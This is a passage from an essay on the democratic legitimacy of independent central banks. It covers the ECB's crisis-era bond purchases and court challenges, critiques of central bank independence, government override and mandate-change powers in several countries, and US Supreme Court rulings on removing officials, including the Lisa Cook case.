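Defenders of the purchases reply that a central bank has no neutral option, since doing nothing would also have redistributed income. *Financial Citizenship* explains that officials chose loose policy because they believed inaction in a crisis would hurt ordinary people even more, and that many economic historians think looser policy could have prevented the Great Depression. *Innocent Bystanders?* (Coibion et al., 2017) found that unexpectedly tight monetary policy increased inequality in the United States.

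The defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks unelected officials should never affect who gets what, but it doesn't show that buying bonds was the fairest way to support the economy. A government could instead have sent every household a cheque, paid for by taxing the people who gained from higher asset prices. A central bank usually has no authority to do either, so the choice of its tools partly decides who benefits.

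The purchases also require choices about industries. A central bank that buys company bonds in proportion to the market will buy many from oil and other carbon-intensive companies, because they issue a lot of them. If it avoids those companies, it is making climate policy. The ECB's statute gives little guidance on such choices. For example, it requires "adequate" collateral for loans without defining the word.

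Central bankers often follow the wishes of elected politicians even when no law requires it. *Central Banks* notes that a few days after Joe Biden won the presidency in 2020, the Federal Reserve announced it would join an international network of central banks concerned with climate change. It left the network in January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office. Such deference makes a central bank less likely to stray far from what the government wants, but nobody voted for either decision, and a bank that anticipates the president's wishes makes little use of its independence.

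### The ECB in the euro crisis

In August 2011 investors were demanding ever higher interest rates to lend to Italy. The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote confidentially to the Italian prime minister. They asked him to balance the budget by 2013, reform pensions, make it easier to dismiss workers and open local public services to competition. They wanted him to do much of this by decree, with Parliament approving the decrees by the end of September. Three days later the ECB began buying Italian bonds. The letter did not explicitly make the purchases conditional on the reforms, but when a newspaper published it, many Italians concluded that they were.

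Trichet had been more explicit with Ireland. In November 2010 he told its finance minister that the ECB would authorize further emergency loans to Irish banks only if the government requested an international rescue conditional on spending cuts and reforms.

The ECB had reasons to make demands, since it was taking large risks on countries that might not repay and the euro area had no finance ministry to set conditions. But pensions and employment law are far removed from monetary policy, and Italian voters could not remove Trichet if they disliked his advice. The EU treaties forbid governments to instruct the ECB but do not stop it from putting pressure on them.

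In July 2012 Draghi, now president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. That September the ECB announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a government's short-term bonds, provided the government had accepted a rescue programme with conditions. It has never bought any bonds under the plan. The promise alone reassured investors, and the interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from over 7% in July to a little over 5% by the end of the year.

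Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and several other Germans challenged the plan in their country's Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that the ECB was making economic policy, which the treaties leave to elected governments, and was financing governments, which the treaties forbid. Most of the German judges were inclined to agree, but in 2014 they asked the EU's Court of Justice for its opinion. In *Gauweiler*, the Court of Justice treated the plan as monetary policy because it was meant to make the ECB's interest rates effective in every euro country, even though it would also help governments in trouble. The German court accepted this ruling in 2016.

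From 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to raise inflation from well below its target. The Court of Justice upheld these purchases too, in *Weiss* (2018), but this time the German Constitutional Court rejected its ruling. In May 2020 the German court held that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the benefits of the purchases against their effects on savers, house prices and public finances. It also held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by reviewing the ECB so leniently, and that *Weiss* did not bind Germany. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB supplied a proper justification. The ECB released documents explaining its reasoning, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied that July.

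The judges disagreed about who may decide where the ECB's mandate ends. If only the EU's own court may decide, and it is lenient, EU institutions can enlarge their powers without the consent of the parliaments that granted them. But if every national court may decide, the same purchase could be lawful in France and unlawful in Germany. The German court wanted to keep the ECB out of economic policy, yet it demanded that the bank weigh savers' losses against other people's gains, which is the sort of judgement that Goodhart wanted to leave to politicians.

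### Do central banks favour finance?

Milton Friedman objected to central bank independence in 1962, when the Federal Reserve seemed to be doing well. The Hoover Institution lists his reasons. He thought unchecked power for unelected officials had no place in a liberal society. He also thought nobody was clearly responsible for the money supply, because the Treasury affected it too by managing government debt. He disliked the banking industry's role in governing the Fed. Finally, he thought too much depended on one person, and that the Great Depression might have been avoidable if Benjamin Strong, the Fed's most capable official of the 1920s, had not died in 1928.

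Friedman did not want politicians to set interest rates either. He wanted a Treasury office to carry out his money-growth rule. The inflation of the next two decades persuaded most economists that he was wrong about independence, because Presidents Johnson and Nixon had both pressed the Fed to keep rates low. But in 1981 the Christian Science Monitor's *Friedman on the Fed* reported that he still wanted the Fed's board moved into the Treasury, and thought even Congress would have done better than the Fed over the previous thirty years. The episode doesn't settle the dispute, because the Fed was legally independent throughout and still gave way to presidential pressure.

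In a 1998 lecture, Joseph Stiglitz accepted that a central bank may be independent but objected to the choice of who runs it. Lenders dislike inflation because it reduces the real value of debts, but the higher interest rates that restrain it put some workers out of a job. Stiglitz argued that financiers had too much influence over this trade-off and workers too little. He wanted the decision-makers to be more representative of the people their decisions affect.

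The Fed's structure partly supports this complaint. Each of its twelve regional banks has nine directors, including three who represent banks and three who represent the public. In 2008 the New York Fed's chairman, who was supposed to represent the public, sat on the board of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *Financial Citizenship* reports that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called this "indefensible" but warned that a regulator also needs people who understand finance. In 2010 Congress stopped the directors who represent banks from voting on regional bank presidents.

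A more representative committee might put more weight on employment, which in the model of inflation bias leads to higher inflation and, on average, no extra jobs. Stiglitz could answer that this result depends on the model, and that financiers may put less weight on employment than the public does even in a deep recession, when employment matters most.

Riles thinks central bankers should admit that their work involves value choices. Under Tucker's principles, officials who admit to making large distributive choices concede that they have exceeded their authority as unelected officials, but they look dishonest if they deny it. Riles therefore looks for legitimacy in a different relationship with the public. Japanese policymakers, for instance, made predictions about "Mrs Watanabe", an imaginary housewife who manages her family's savings, but hardly ever consulted the millions of real women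 in that position. Riles wants central banks to seek out such people and show what they have learned from them. This could improve policy, but a bank could meet most of the requirement without changing anything it does.

In *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies*, the economic historian Éric Monnet compares a central bank to an insurer whose contract cannot list every event it might have to cover. Legislators in the 1990s could not have written instructions for a pandemic or climate change. Monnet concludes that a mandate alone can never make a central bank's decisions legitimate, and that elected representatives need to debate its choices as they arise.

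Parliaments are currently badly equipped to scrutinise central banks. The ECB has more than 400 full-time economists, while the European Parliament usually commissions four outside reports for each hearing. Monnet proposes a European Credit Council, which could resemble the US Congressional Budget Office. It would work out alternative policies and their effects on jobs, public debt and the environment. The ECB would still make the final decision but would have to explain why its own policy was better.

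Leah Downey answered Monnet in *Democratic Central Banking: Power Not Deliberation*. She thinks debate is not enough if the legislature has no part in the decision. In her book *Our Money* (2024), she argues against central bank independence and wants legislatures to revisit monetary policy regularly and use their power over it. Parliament once had to renew the Bank of England's charter periodically, which is a precedent of sorts. Regular decisions by the legislature would help keep the central bank's power revocable in practice, because legislators who have to make decisions about money every few years have a reason to understand it. But each renewal would revive the problem of time inconsistency, because someone who agrees a five-year wage contract a year before the renewal cannot rely on the present policy for most of the contract.

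### What the public knows and thinks

Few people could take part in these arguments. In a 2014 Pew Research Center quiz, 24% of Americans picked Janet Yellen from a list as the chair of the Fed, and 17% chose Alan Greenspan, who had left eight years earlier. Van der Cruijsen, Jansen and de Haan (2015) surveyed Dutch households and found that their knowledge of the ECB's objectives was far from perfect. In the Bank of England's surveys, many more people have picked the Bank from a list as the body that sets interest rates than could name it unprompted.

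Moravcsik could cite these results as evidence that people are content to leave monetary policy to others. Follesdal and Hix could reply that people know little because parties give them no reason to learn. Both explanations predict that people will know little, so surveys of knowledge can't be used to choose between them.

The public notices how central banks perform. Gallup found that 58% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, in 2020, but only 36% did in 2023, after inflation rose. In the Bank of England's survey, dissatisfied respondents outnumbered satisfied ones in 2022 for the first time since the survey began in 1999. Trust in the ECB fell sharply during the euro crisis, yet Felix Roth and Lars Jonung found that support for the euro itself held up well. Many Europeans evidently could distinguish the currency from the people running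 it, which is a little more encouraging than Follesdal and Hix's account suggests.

Falling trust in central banks does not prove a democratic deficit, since voters also lose confidence in elected governments when prices rise. However, voters can remove an elected government at the next election, but not central bankers.

### Which faults could a better mandate repair?

Legislators could deal with several of these criticisms and still leave interest rates to the experts. They could specify which assets a central bank may buy and require a parliamentary vote on purchases above a certain size. They could keep bankers off its boards, and forbid it to demand pension reform from a government that needs its help. But in a crisis, a list of permitted assets drawn up years earlier might prevent the bank from making the one purchase that would stop a panic.

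Friedman's objection to discretion would also disappear if anyone could write a complete rule, since it would then hardly matter who applied it. Monnet doubts that anyone can, and the history of Friedman's own money-growth rule supports him. A tighter mandate would weaken Stiglitz's complaint but not remove it, because a committee with an exact inflation target still decides how many jobs to risk in reaching it.

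Downey objects to insulation itself. In her view, a precise mandate that worked well for thirty years might make matters worse, because legislators would have no reason to think about money and would gradually lose the ability to govern it. The same would be true if an AI system carried out the mandate. Follesdal and Hix's demand for political contest is easier to satisfy, but only if a party that wins an election can change the mandate. A British party could campaign for a 3% inflation target and, once in government, have the Treasury adopt it at the next annual review. No party in the euro area could make that promise, even if the ECB's mandate were carefully rewritten, unless it also became easier to amend.

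## Can elected governments take the power back?

A government that dislikes its central bank's interest rate has three ways to recover control. It can override the bank once, ordering a different rate without changing the institution. It can have the legislature change the mandate, so the same officials pursue a different aim. Or it can abolish the bank. Tucker, van 't Klooster and Dahl all defend delegation partly because a legislature can withdraw it, so their case depends on whether legislatures ever do, and on what they lose by doing so.

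### Overruling one decision

In 1961 the Canadian government had no legal way to change the Bank of Canada's policy, so it tried to remove the Bank's governor, James Coyne. Coyne had kept interest rates above American levels and publicly blamed government deficits for the country's economic troubles. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) quotes the finance minister, Donald Fleming, insisting that the government had no power over the Bank and was not responsible for its actions. Fleming and Coyne exchanged letters but never met to discuss how their policies should fit together. In June the government introduced a one-sentence bill that declared the governor's office vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, an appointed chamber with an opposition majority, rejected it. Coyne resigned in July anyway.

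Nobody in the dispute thought the Bank should have the final say, and even Coyne (1961) said the government bore ultimate responsibility for monetary policy. But Canada had no procedure for exercising that responsibility. Before Louis Rasminsky agreed to succeed Coyne, he told the government how he thought one should work, and he then published his terms. Rasminsky (1961) wrote that the Bank would ordinarily run monetary policy, but that a government that disapproved would have both the right and the responsibility to direct it. He added that a governor who could not carry out the direction in good conscience should resign.

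Canada's Parliament gave the government the power to direct the central bank in 1967. The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) lets the finance minister, after consulting the governor and with the cabinet's approval, give the Bank a written directive in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish the directive at once and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days, but Parliament does not have to approve it.

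Canada's finance minister can legally issue a directive to the Bank of Canada with little difficulty, but the consequences would be hard to manage. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) reports that when a parliamentary committee recommended keeping the directive in 1992, the understanding was that using it would trigger the governor's immediate resignation. A minister who wanted a lower rate for six months would therefore also have to find a new governor while investors were deciding whether to sell Canadian bonds. The paper proposes making the directive even harder to use by requiring the minister to bring it to the House of Commons as a motion first. Opposition parties could question it there, and markets could react before it took effect.

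Britain's override is narrower. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets the Treasury direct the Bank by order only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. A chancellor who merely thinks the interest rate is half a point too high could not honestly claim that these conditions apply. The order takes effect immediately but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

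Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 lets the government overrule the Reserve Bank without an emergency, but both sides must make their case in public. According to *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025), the treasurer and the Bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position, and the treasurer may then recommend a policy to the governor-general, who decides it on the advice of ministers. The treasurer must tell the Bank that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and the Bank must carry it out. The treasurer then puts the order, the government's explanation and the Bank's statement before both houses of parliament.

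### Australia's attempt to give up its override

In 2023 an independent panel advised Australia to repeal ministers' power to overrule the Reserve Bank's decisions. The *Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia* (2023) noted that no government had ever used the power, but that a future one might abandon this convention, or threaten to, and so undermine the Bank. The panel thought parliament should set the Bank's objectives in law and leave decisions to the Bank. A panel member later told a Senate committee that such a power was not generally a feature of best practice, although Canada and Britain both have one.

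The government introduced a bill that followed this advice. Ian Macfarlane, who had run the Reserve Bank from 1996 to 2006, told the committee that repeal would be a big mistake. He argued that if the government and the Bank ever had a serious disagreement, parliament could still intervene, but it would be writing rules in a hurry during a crisis, and they would probably be worse than section 11. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* includes his evidence, and the opposition senators who wrote it selected testimony to support keeping the power. But Peter Costello, treasurer from 1996 to 2007, made the same argument, and the panel itself also said that a government could take a bill to parliament.

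The opposition first supported repeal and then opposed it, so the government made a deal with the Greens. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the Greens had earlier wanted the treasurer to use the override immediately to force interest rates down. The government refused but agreed to keep the power. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) leaves the override in place and repeals only the first subsection of section 11, a duty to keep the government informed that now appears elsewhere in the law.

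### Changing the mandate

The same Australian act gave the Bank a new mandate to pursue price stability and full employment, with the nation's general prosperity as an overarching objective. Parliament took a year to pass the bill, from November 2023 to November 2024, and it came into force in March 2025.

New Zealand has changed its central bank's goals faster. Before 1989 ministers controlled monetary policy and could use it for several purposes. The 1989 law made price stability the only goal and left the Bank to pursue it. In March 2018 a Labour-led government and the incoming governor signed an agreement that added support for maximum sustainable employment, and parliament wrote the new aim into law that December. The Australian review, finished in March 2023, still grouped New Zealand with the United States as countries whose central banks had two equal goals. In October 2023 voters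 elected a government led by the National Party, which had promised to remove the employment goal. The new government passed the law under urgency within a month of taking office.

The change did very little harm, but little was at stake. Both governments kept the inflation target at 1–3%. In 2022 the Bank judged that inflation was too high and employment was above its sustainable level, so both goals called for higher interest rates, and removing one made little difference to the Bank's next decisions. A government that raised the inflation target to 6% would learn much more about the harm a mandate change can do. The 1989 change was more demanding. Unemployment reached about 11% in 1991 as the Bank brought inflation down, but New Zealand was also cutting subsidies and tariffs, so it is hard to say how many of the job losses were due to the new mandate.

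New Zealand can act quickly because its parliament has a single chamber, and a government with a majority there needs no one else's consent. An American president who wanted to remove the Fed's employment goal would need the approval of both houses of Congress, and in practice usually the votes of sixty of the hundred senators.

Governments can change some mandates without a new law. In December 2003 the British chancellor, Gordon Brown, who had the power to set the inflation target, replaced the 2.5% target with one of 2% on a different price index. In Canada, the government and the Bank of Canada renew their agreement on the target every five years. Kronick and his co-authors note that the 2021 renewal kept the 2% target but added language about supporting maximum employment, and they regard such additions as a risk to independence.

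A new mandate leaves officials free to choose how to meet it, so it is a poor tool for a minister who wants a lower interest rate next month. But it applies to every later decision, and a party can propose it in a manifesto.

### Abolishing the body

The Second Bank of the United States ended because its charter expired. Congress had granted the charter in 1816 for twenty years. Private investors owned four-fifths of the Bank, but it held the federal government's deposits and could restrain other banks' lending by demanding coin for their banknotes. In July 1832 Congress voted to renew the charter early. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, attacking the Bank as a privileged monopoly, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Jackson won re-election that autumn. In 1833 he dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to move the government's deposits to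 other banks, and appointed one who would.

The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, responded by cutting back its loans. The Bank's loss of deposits justified some reduction, but he also hoped that financial distress would push Congress to renew the charter. Businesses failed, but Congress did not renew it. Laws on revocation seldom cover this danger, that an agent will use its delegated power to punish the public for withdrawing it.

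The charter lapsed in 1836, and a severe financial panic followed in 1837. Historians disagree about how much Jackson was to blame, because changes in British lending and in flows of silver also played a part. The longer-term harm is easier to see, since the United States had no central bank until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914 and suffered repeated banking panics in between.

Because the bank's charter had an expiry date, Jackson could end the bank by blocking its renewal, which took only his veto and the support of a little over a third of one house. He would have needed majorities in both houses to abolish a permanent bank. Downey's proposal that legislatures revisit monetary policy regularly could likewise shift the burden to the central bank's supporters, if the bank's powers lapsed whenever the legislature failed to agree.

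Congress abolished the US Civil Aeronautics Board with much less trouble. From 1938 the Board and its immediate predecessor decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. By the 1970s critics could point to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the Board did not regulate and which charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length. Even the Board's chair, the economist Alfred Kahn, wanted to deregulate. In 1978 Congress passed a deregulation law by huge majorities. The law phased out the Board's control of routes and then of fares, and closed the Board at the start of 1985.

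Legislators decided that nobody needed to set air fares and left them to competition, rather than taking back the Board's power to set them. A country that abolished its central bank but kept its own currency would still need somebody to decide how much money to create.

Britain's plan to abolish NHS England is a better test of whether a government can take back a function it has delegated. NHS England has overseen the health service's budget and performance in England since 2013. In March 2025, when it had about 15,000 staff, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the Department of Health and Social Care would absorb it within about two years. He said this would return the service to democratic control, but ministers had held a general power to direct NHS England since 2022. They objected mainly to paying two organizations to do overlapping work.

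Abolishing NHS England requires an act of Parliament. The House of Commons was due to complete its stages of the bill on 7–8 September 2026, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). By then other ministers had inherited the plan, and the Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026) treated their commitment to it as an open question. The government was still changing its proposals in late October. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) records a decision to preserve the legal status of HSSIB, the body that investigates failures of patient safety. Redundancies at NHS England, the department and local health boards may cost about £1 billion. But the department can hire the people who do the work now, so the work need not stop during the transfer.

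### The European Central Bank

No single parliament can use any of these routes against the European Central Bank. The EU treaties forbid governments to instruct the bank, which rules out an override. The treaties also set the bank's mandate and guarantee its independence, and changing either requires the agreement of all 27 member states, six of which do not use the euro. Each state must then ratify the change under its own constitution, so one parliament, or one referendum in Ireland, can stop it. In March 2011 EU leaders unanimously agreed to add two sentences to the treaties so that euro countries could set up a permanent rescue fund, but the amendment did not come into force until May 2013.

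A country that cannot change the ECB could try to leave the euro, but the treaties contain no procedure for doing so. Phoebus Athanassiou, a lawyer at the ECB, concluded in a 2009 paper that a country could lawfully leave only by leaving the EU as well. That takes up to two years from formal notice unless the parties agree otherwise.

The practical steps are harder. The country would need a new currency and a law converting wages, bank deposits and domestic debts into it. People who expected the new money to lose value would withdraw their euros first, so the government would probably have to close the banks and restrict transfers abroad before it announced anything. Debts under foreign law would stay in euros. If a government owed €100 billion of such debt and its new currency, introduced at one to the euro, then lost 30% of its value, the debt would cost about 143 billion in the new money.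 The national central bank might also owe the ECB a large sum. In January 2017 Mario Draghi told two Italian members of the European Parliament that a departing country would have to settle such debts in full. Italy's were then roughly €360 billion.

Greece came close to leaving the euro in 2015. After talks with its creditors broke down and the ECB refused to increase emergency lending to Greek banks, the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July voters rejected the creditors' terms by 61% to 39%. Eight days later the government accepted a similarly harsh deal. It gave way because it judged the transition to a national currency unbearable, not because Greece lacked the skill to run its own monetary policy. The country still had a national central bank with economists who could have set an interest rate.

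### The routes compared

| Route and case | Who must agree | How long it takes | Main cost | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override: Australia, section 11 | Treasurer and governor-general, on ministers' advice | No fixed period | A public dispute, with both sides' reasons before parliament | Never; ministers have threatened it |
| Override: Canada's directive | Finance minister and cabinet | Immediate | Probably the governor's resignation | Never |
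| Override: UK reserve power | Treasury, then both Houses within 28 days | Immediate | Declaring an economic emergency | Never |
| Mandate: New Zealand, 1989 | Parliament | Months | Possibly part of the high unemployment that followed | Yes |
| Mandate: New Zealand, 2018 | Finance minister and governor, then parliament | About nine months from agreement to law | Little | Yes |
| Mandate: New Zealand, 2023 | Parliament | Under a month from taking office | Little | Yes |
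| Abolition: Second Bank of the United States | President and over a third of one house, to block renewal | Nearly four years from veto to expiry | Credit squeeze; no central bank until 1914 | Yes |
| Abolition: Civil Aeronautics Board | Congress and president | Six years from law to closure | Small, since competition replaced it | Yes |
| Abolition: NHS England | Parliament | About two years planned | Redundancies and upheaval | Under way |
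| Changing the ECB's mandate or independence | All 27 EU states | Probably years | Any state can block it | No |
| Leaving the euro | One state, perhaps by leaving the EU | Unknown | Bank closures, capital controls, possible default | No |

### What an unused override shows

Australian governments have not used their override for more than sixty years, Canadian governments for nearly sixty and British governments for 28. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that no Canadian minister has ever issued a directive. This record alone is weak evidence that the central banks are independent, because an override can also go unused when a central bank simply does as it is told. From 1946 to 1997 the Treasury had a broad legal power to direct the Bank of England and never formally used it, because chancellors got the interest rates they wanted without it.

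In Lohmann's model, an override can work without anyone using it, because the bank adjusts its policy to avoid provoking the government. Some Australian evidence fits this model. Macfarlane told the Senate committee that senior Reserve Bank officials often talked about section 11, the override provision, and were very conscious of it. Morris describes two occasions when politicians used it as a threat. In 1982 John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the Reserve Bank to release some of the money that commercial banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent it to home buyers. The outgoing governor warned of "civil war", and his successor proposed alternatives. Howard asked whether the Bank was refusing and raised the possibility of using the override, and the Bank agreed to the release. Paul Keating says he once threatened to use the override to make the Bank raise interest rates, and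 that the threat worked.

These stories show that the threat was once credible, but they are weaker evidence about the present. Keating is describing his own success, and Howard's demand concerned bank deposits, not the interest rate. Both episodes happened before August 1996, when the government formally recognized the Bank's independence.

Morris thinks such threats start useful private conversations and discourage groupthink, while the review panel feared this kind of pressure. Section 11 makes a treasurer accept responsibility in public, but Howard got what he wanted without using its procedure. Macfarlane believed the formal procedure protects the Bank from everyday meddling, presumably because a governor can tell a treasurer to use it or accept the Bank's decision, but in 1982 the Bank gave way instead.

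There is also evidence that the overrides have become too politically risky to use. The journalist Paul Kelly, whom Morris quotes, called Australia's override "the nuclear button of monetary policy destined never to be pushed". In 2024 high interest rates were hurting Australian borrowers, an election was approaching and the Greens were demanding a cut, but the treasurer still would not use the power. Perhaps he agreed with the Reserve Bank. However, Morris observes that politicians stress the Bank's independence while the public blames it for the cost of living, and a minister who used the veto would lose that excuse. In Canada, the finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the Bank of Canada's interest-rate decision in September 2023. Public comment is a much less risky way for a minister to apply pressure than a directive, because the minister takes no responsibility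 for the result.

Governments do override expert agencies outside monetary policy. Since 1973, German economics ministers have authorized about ten mergers that the Federal Cartel Office had prohibited. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel let the supermarket chain Edeka take over a rival, against the advice of the Monopoly Commission. The Commission's chair resigned in protest, and a court suspended the permission. The decision hurt Gabriel politically, but it didn't lead investors to sell German government bonds. This suggests that ministers are kept from overriding central banks more by fear of a market panic than by respect for experts.

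The difficulty of using the power is partly intentional, but it must not be so great that a government would avoid using it even in an emergency. Macfarlane had in mind the early 1930s, when Australia's central bank refused to lend a Labor government more money unless it cut wages and pensions, and no procedure existed to settle the dispute. There has been no comparable conflict for decades, so it is unclear whether a treasurer would use section 11 in the next one. Ministers also have no practice in using it, though an Australian treasurer could at least turn to the Treasury for a different interest rate. The Treasury makes its own economic forecasts, and its secretary sits on the board that sets the rate.

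## Who may dismiss the officials, and what happens when politicians try?

A politician who cannot order a change in interest rates, and lacks the votes to change the law, may still be able to replace the official who sets rates. Dismissal is the usual way to regain control of an insulated body because it requires little help from others. It leaves the statute and the mandate unchanged, so the politician doesn't have to defend a new policy in the legislature. It also puts pressure on the remaining officials, who have seen a colleague dismissed for refusing to comply.

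The removal rule matters a great deal at the Federal Reserve, where the seven governors hold seven of the twelve votes on the rate-setting committee. A president who has to wait for vacancies can expect to fill two governors' seats in four years. A president who could dismiss governors at will could remove all seven in a day and, once the Senate confirmed the replacements, would have chosen a majority of the committee.

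### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but provides no way to remove them except impeachment, so the Supreme Court has had to fill the gap. In *Myers* (1926), it ruled that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required that consent. The Court said in broad terms that a president must be able to remove the officers who carry out the laws.

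Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), after telling him that their minds did not "go along together". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the justices unanimously ruled for the estate. They reasoned that the FTC did not share in the president's executive power, because it mostly made reports for Congress and judged disputes much like a court. Congress could therefore protect the commissioners from dismissal.

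Dozens of American commissions relied on that ruling, but later justices narrowed it. In 1988 the Court conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In *Seila Law* (2020) it held, five to four, that Congress could not protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director from dismissal. It applied the same reasoning to the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Ballotpedia notes that neither decision fully overturned the 1935 precedent.

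*Trump v. Slaughter* did so on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that the officers he needs to help exercise it use his power, not their own. Roberts reasoned that the president can answer to voters for what those officers do only if he can dismiss them. The FTC now enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules and sues companies, so the U.S. Supreme Court had little difficulty finding that its commissioners exercise executive power.

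This argument from accountability has some force, because nobody can vote against an FTC commissioner. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention a removal power and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted protected commissions. She also pointed out that the other ways of insulating an agency depend on protection from removal. A rule reserving seats for both parties achieves little if the president can fire everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC.

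Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but raised the problem that the ruling gives the president power that Congress had granted these commissions on the understanding that presidents would not control them. The ruling removed the commissions' insulation but left their power in place instead of returning it to Congress. Congress could take that power back by statute, but a president would probably veto the bill.

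The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other possible responses. For example, Congress could require a quorum so that a president could not fire most of a commission's members and run it through one loyal member. That rule might also leave the commission unable to act.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court decided the case of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, on the same day. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused her of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed both a house in Michigan and a flat in Atlanta as her primary residence. *Collins* had removed the protection from Pulte's post, so the accusation against Cook, who was protected, came from an official the president could dismiss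 at will. President Trump demanded Cook's resignation on social media and then announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office while the case proceeded.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government did not dispute that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors from dismissal, but it argued that only the president may judge what counts as cause, that almost any concern about fitness would do, and that courts could not keep an official in office during a lawsuit. Five Supreme Court justices rejected all three arguments. They held that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the misconduct shows unfitness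 for the job or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would have that risk in mind when they voted.

The majority based its decision on procedure. Under a 1901 precedent, an official with a protected fixed term is entitled to notice and a hearing before dismissal, and a social media post did not meet that requirement. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, although the hearing could be brief and perhaps entirely on paper. The justices did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify dismissing her.

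Four justices dissented. Justice Thomas thought "cause" meant merely having a cause, and that the Constitution let the president dismiss governors at will anyway. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to issuing a full-length opinion on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was not at issue in the case. She also saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities.

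The Fed is also a regulator that writes rules for banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If such powers make FTC commissioners the president's subordinates, they would seem to do the same to Fed governors. Roberts answered by placing the Fed in the tradition of the national bank that the First Congress created in 1791, which influenced the supply of money and was free of presidential control.

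Critics on both sides found this unprincipled. Sotomayor called it an "ad hoc" exception and asked why the founders' worry about political interference should protect only bodies that influence monetary policy. In a 2025 dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Kagan had already mocked an earlier order for "somehow" sparing the Fed. Thomas argued that the early banks had not regulated anyone. Another difference is that private shareholders chose most of those banks' directors, whereas the president nominates all seven Fed governors.

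The critics seem right that history alone cannot support the exception, but the majority's account of that history contains a better argument. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed money until it was almost worthless, and then had to "tie its own hands" by giving that power to a bank. This problem, called time inconsistency, distinguishes interest rates from most of the FTC's work. An exception based on it could cover other bodies that help governments keep their promises. The Court's exception instead covers institutions with an eighteenth-century predecessor, and the Court declined to say that it would protect the Fed if Congress added powers far removed from monetary policy. A new American authority would start without that protection, whether people or software made its decisions.

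### The second attempt to remove Cook

According to a footnote in *Cook*, nothing prevented the president from trying again with proper procedure. He did so on 9 October 2026, when he set up a "committee of inquiry" and stated that Cook "shall" attend a closed White House hearing, with a transcript to be published afterwards.

Three weeks earlier, on 16 September, the Fed had raised interest rates while President Trump was demanding a cut. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed as Fed chair earlier in the year, led the rate-setting committee. Appointing the chair therefore did not get Trump the cut he wanted. Removing Cook would not have changed the outcome of that vote, but it would give him another seat to fill and warn the other governors.

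The three members of the committee of inquiry are Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom the president chose to lead another agency; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. On 17 November Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, released a letter saying Cook would not take part. In it he called the panel a "façade" for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). He said she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel's members and gave her time to examine the evidence, as EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports.

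The White House has moved Lisa Cook's hearing from 5 November to 14 December and has threatened to hold it without her. The committee will then advise whether there is cause to dismiss her. If the president dismisses her, she can go back to court. Both sides have asked the judge to pause the existing lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

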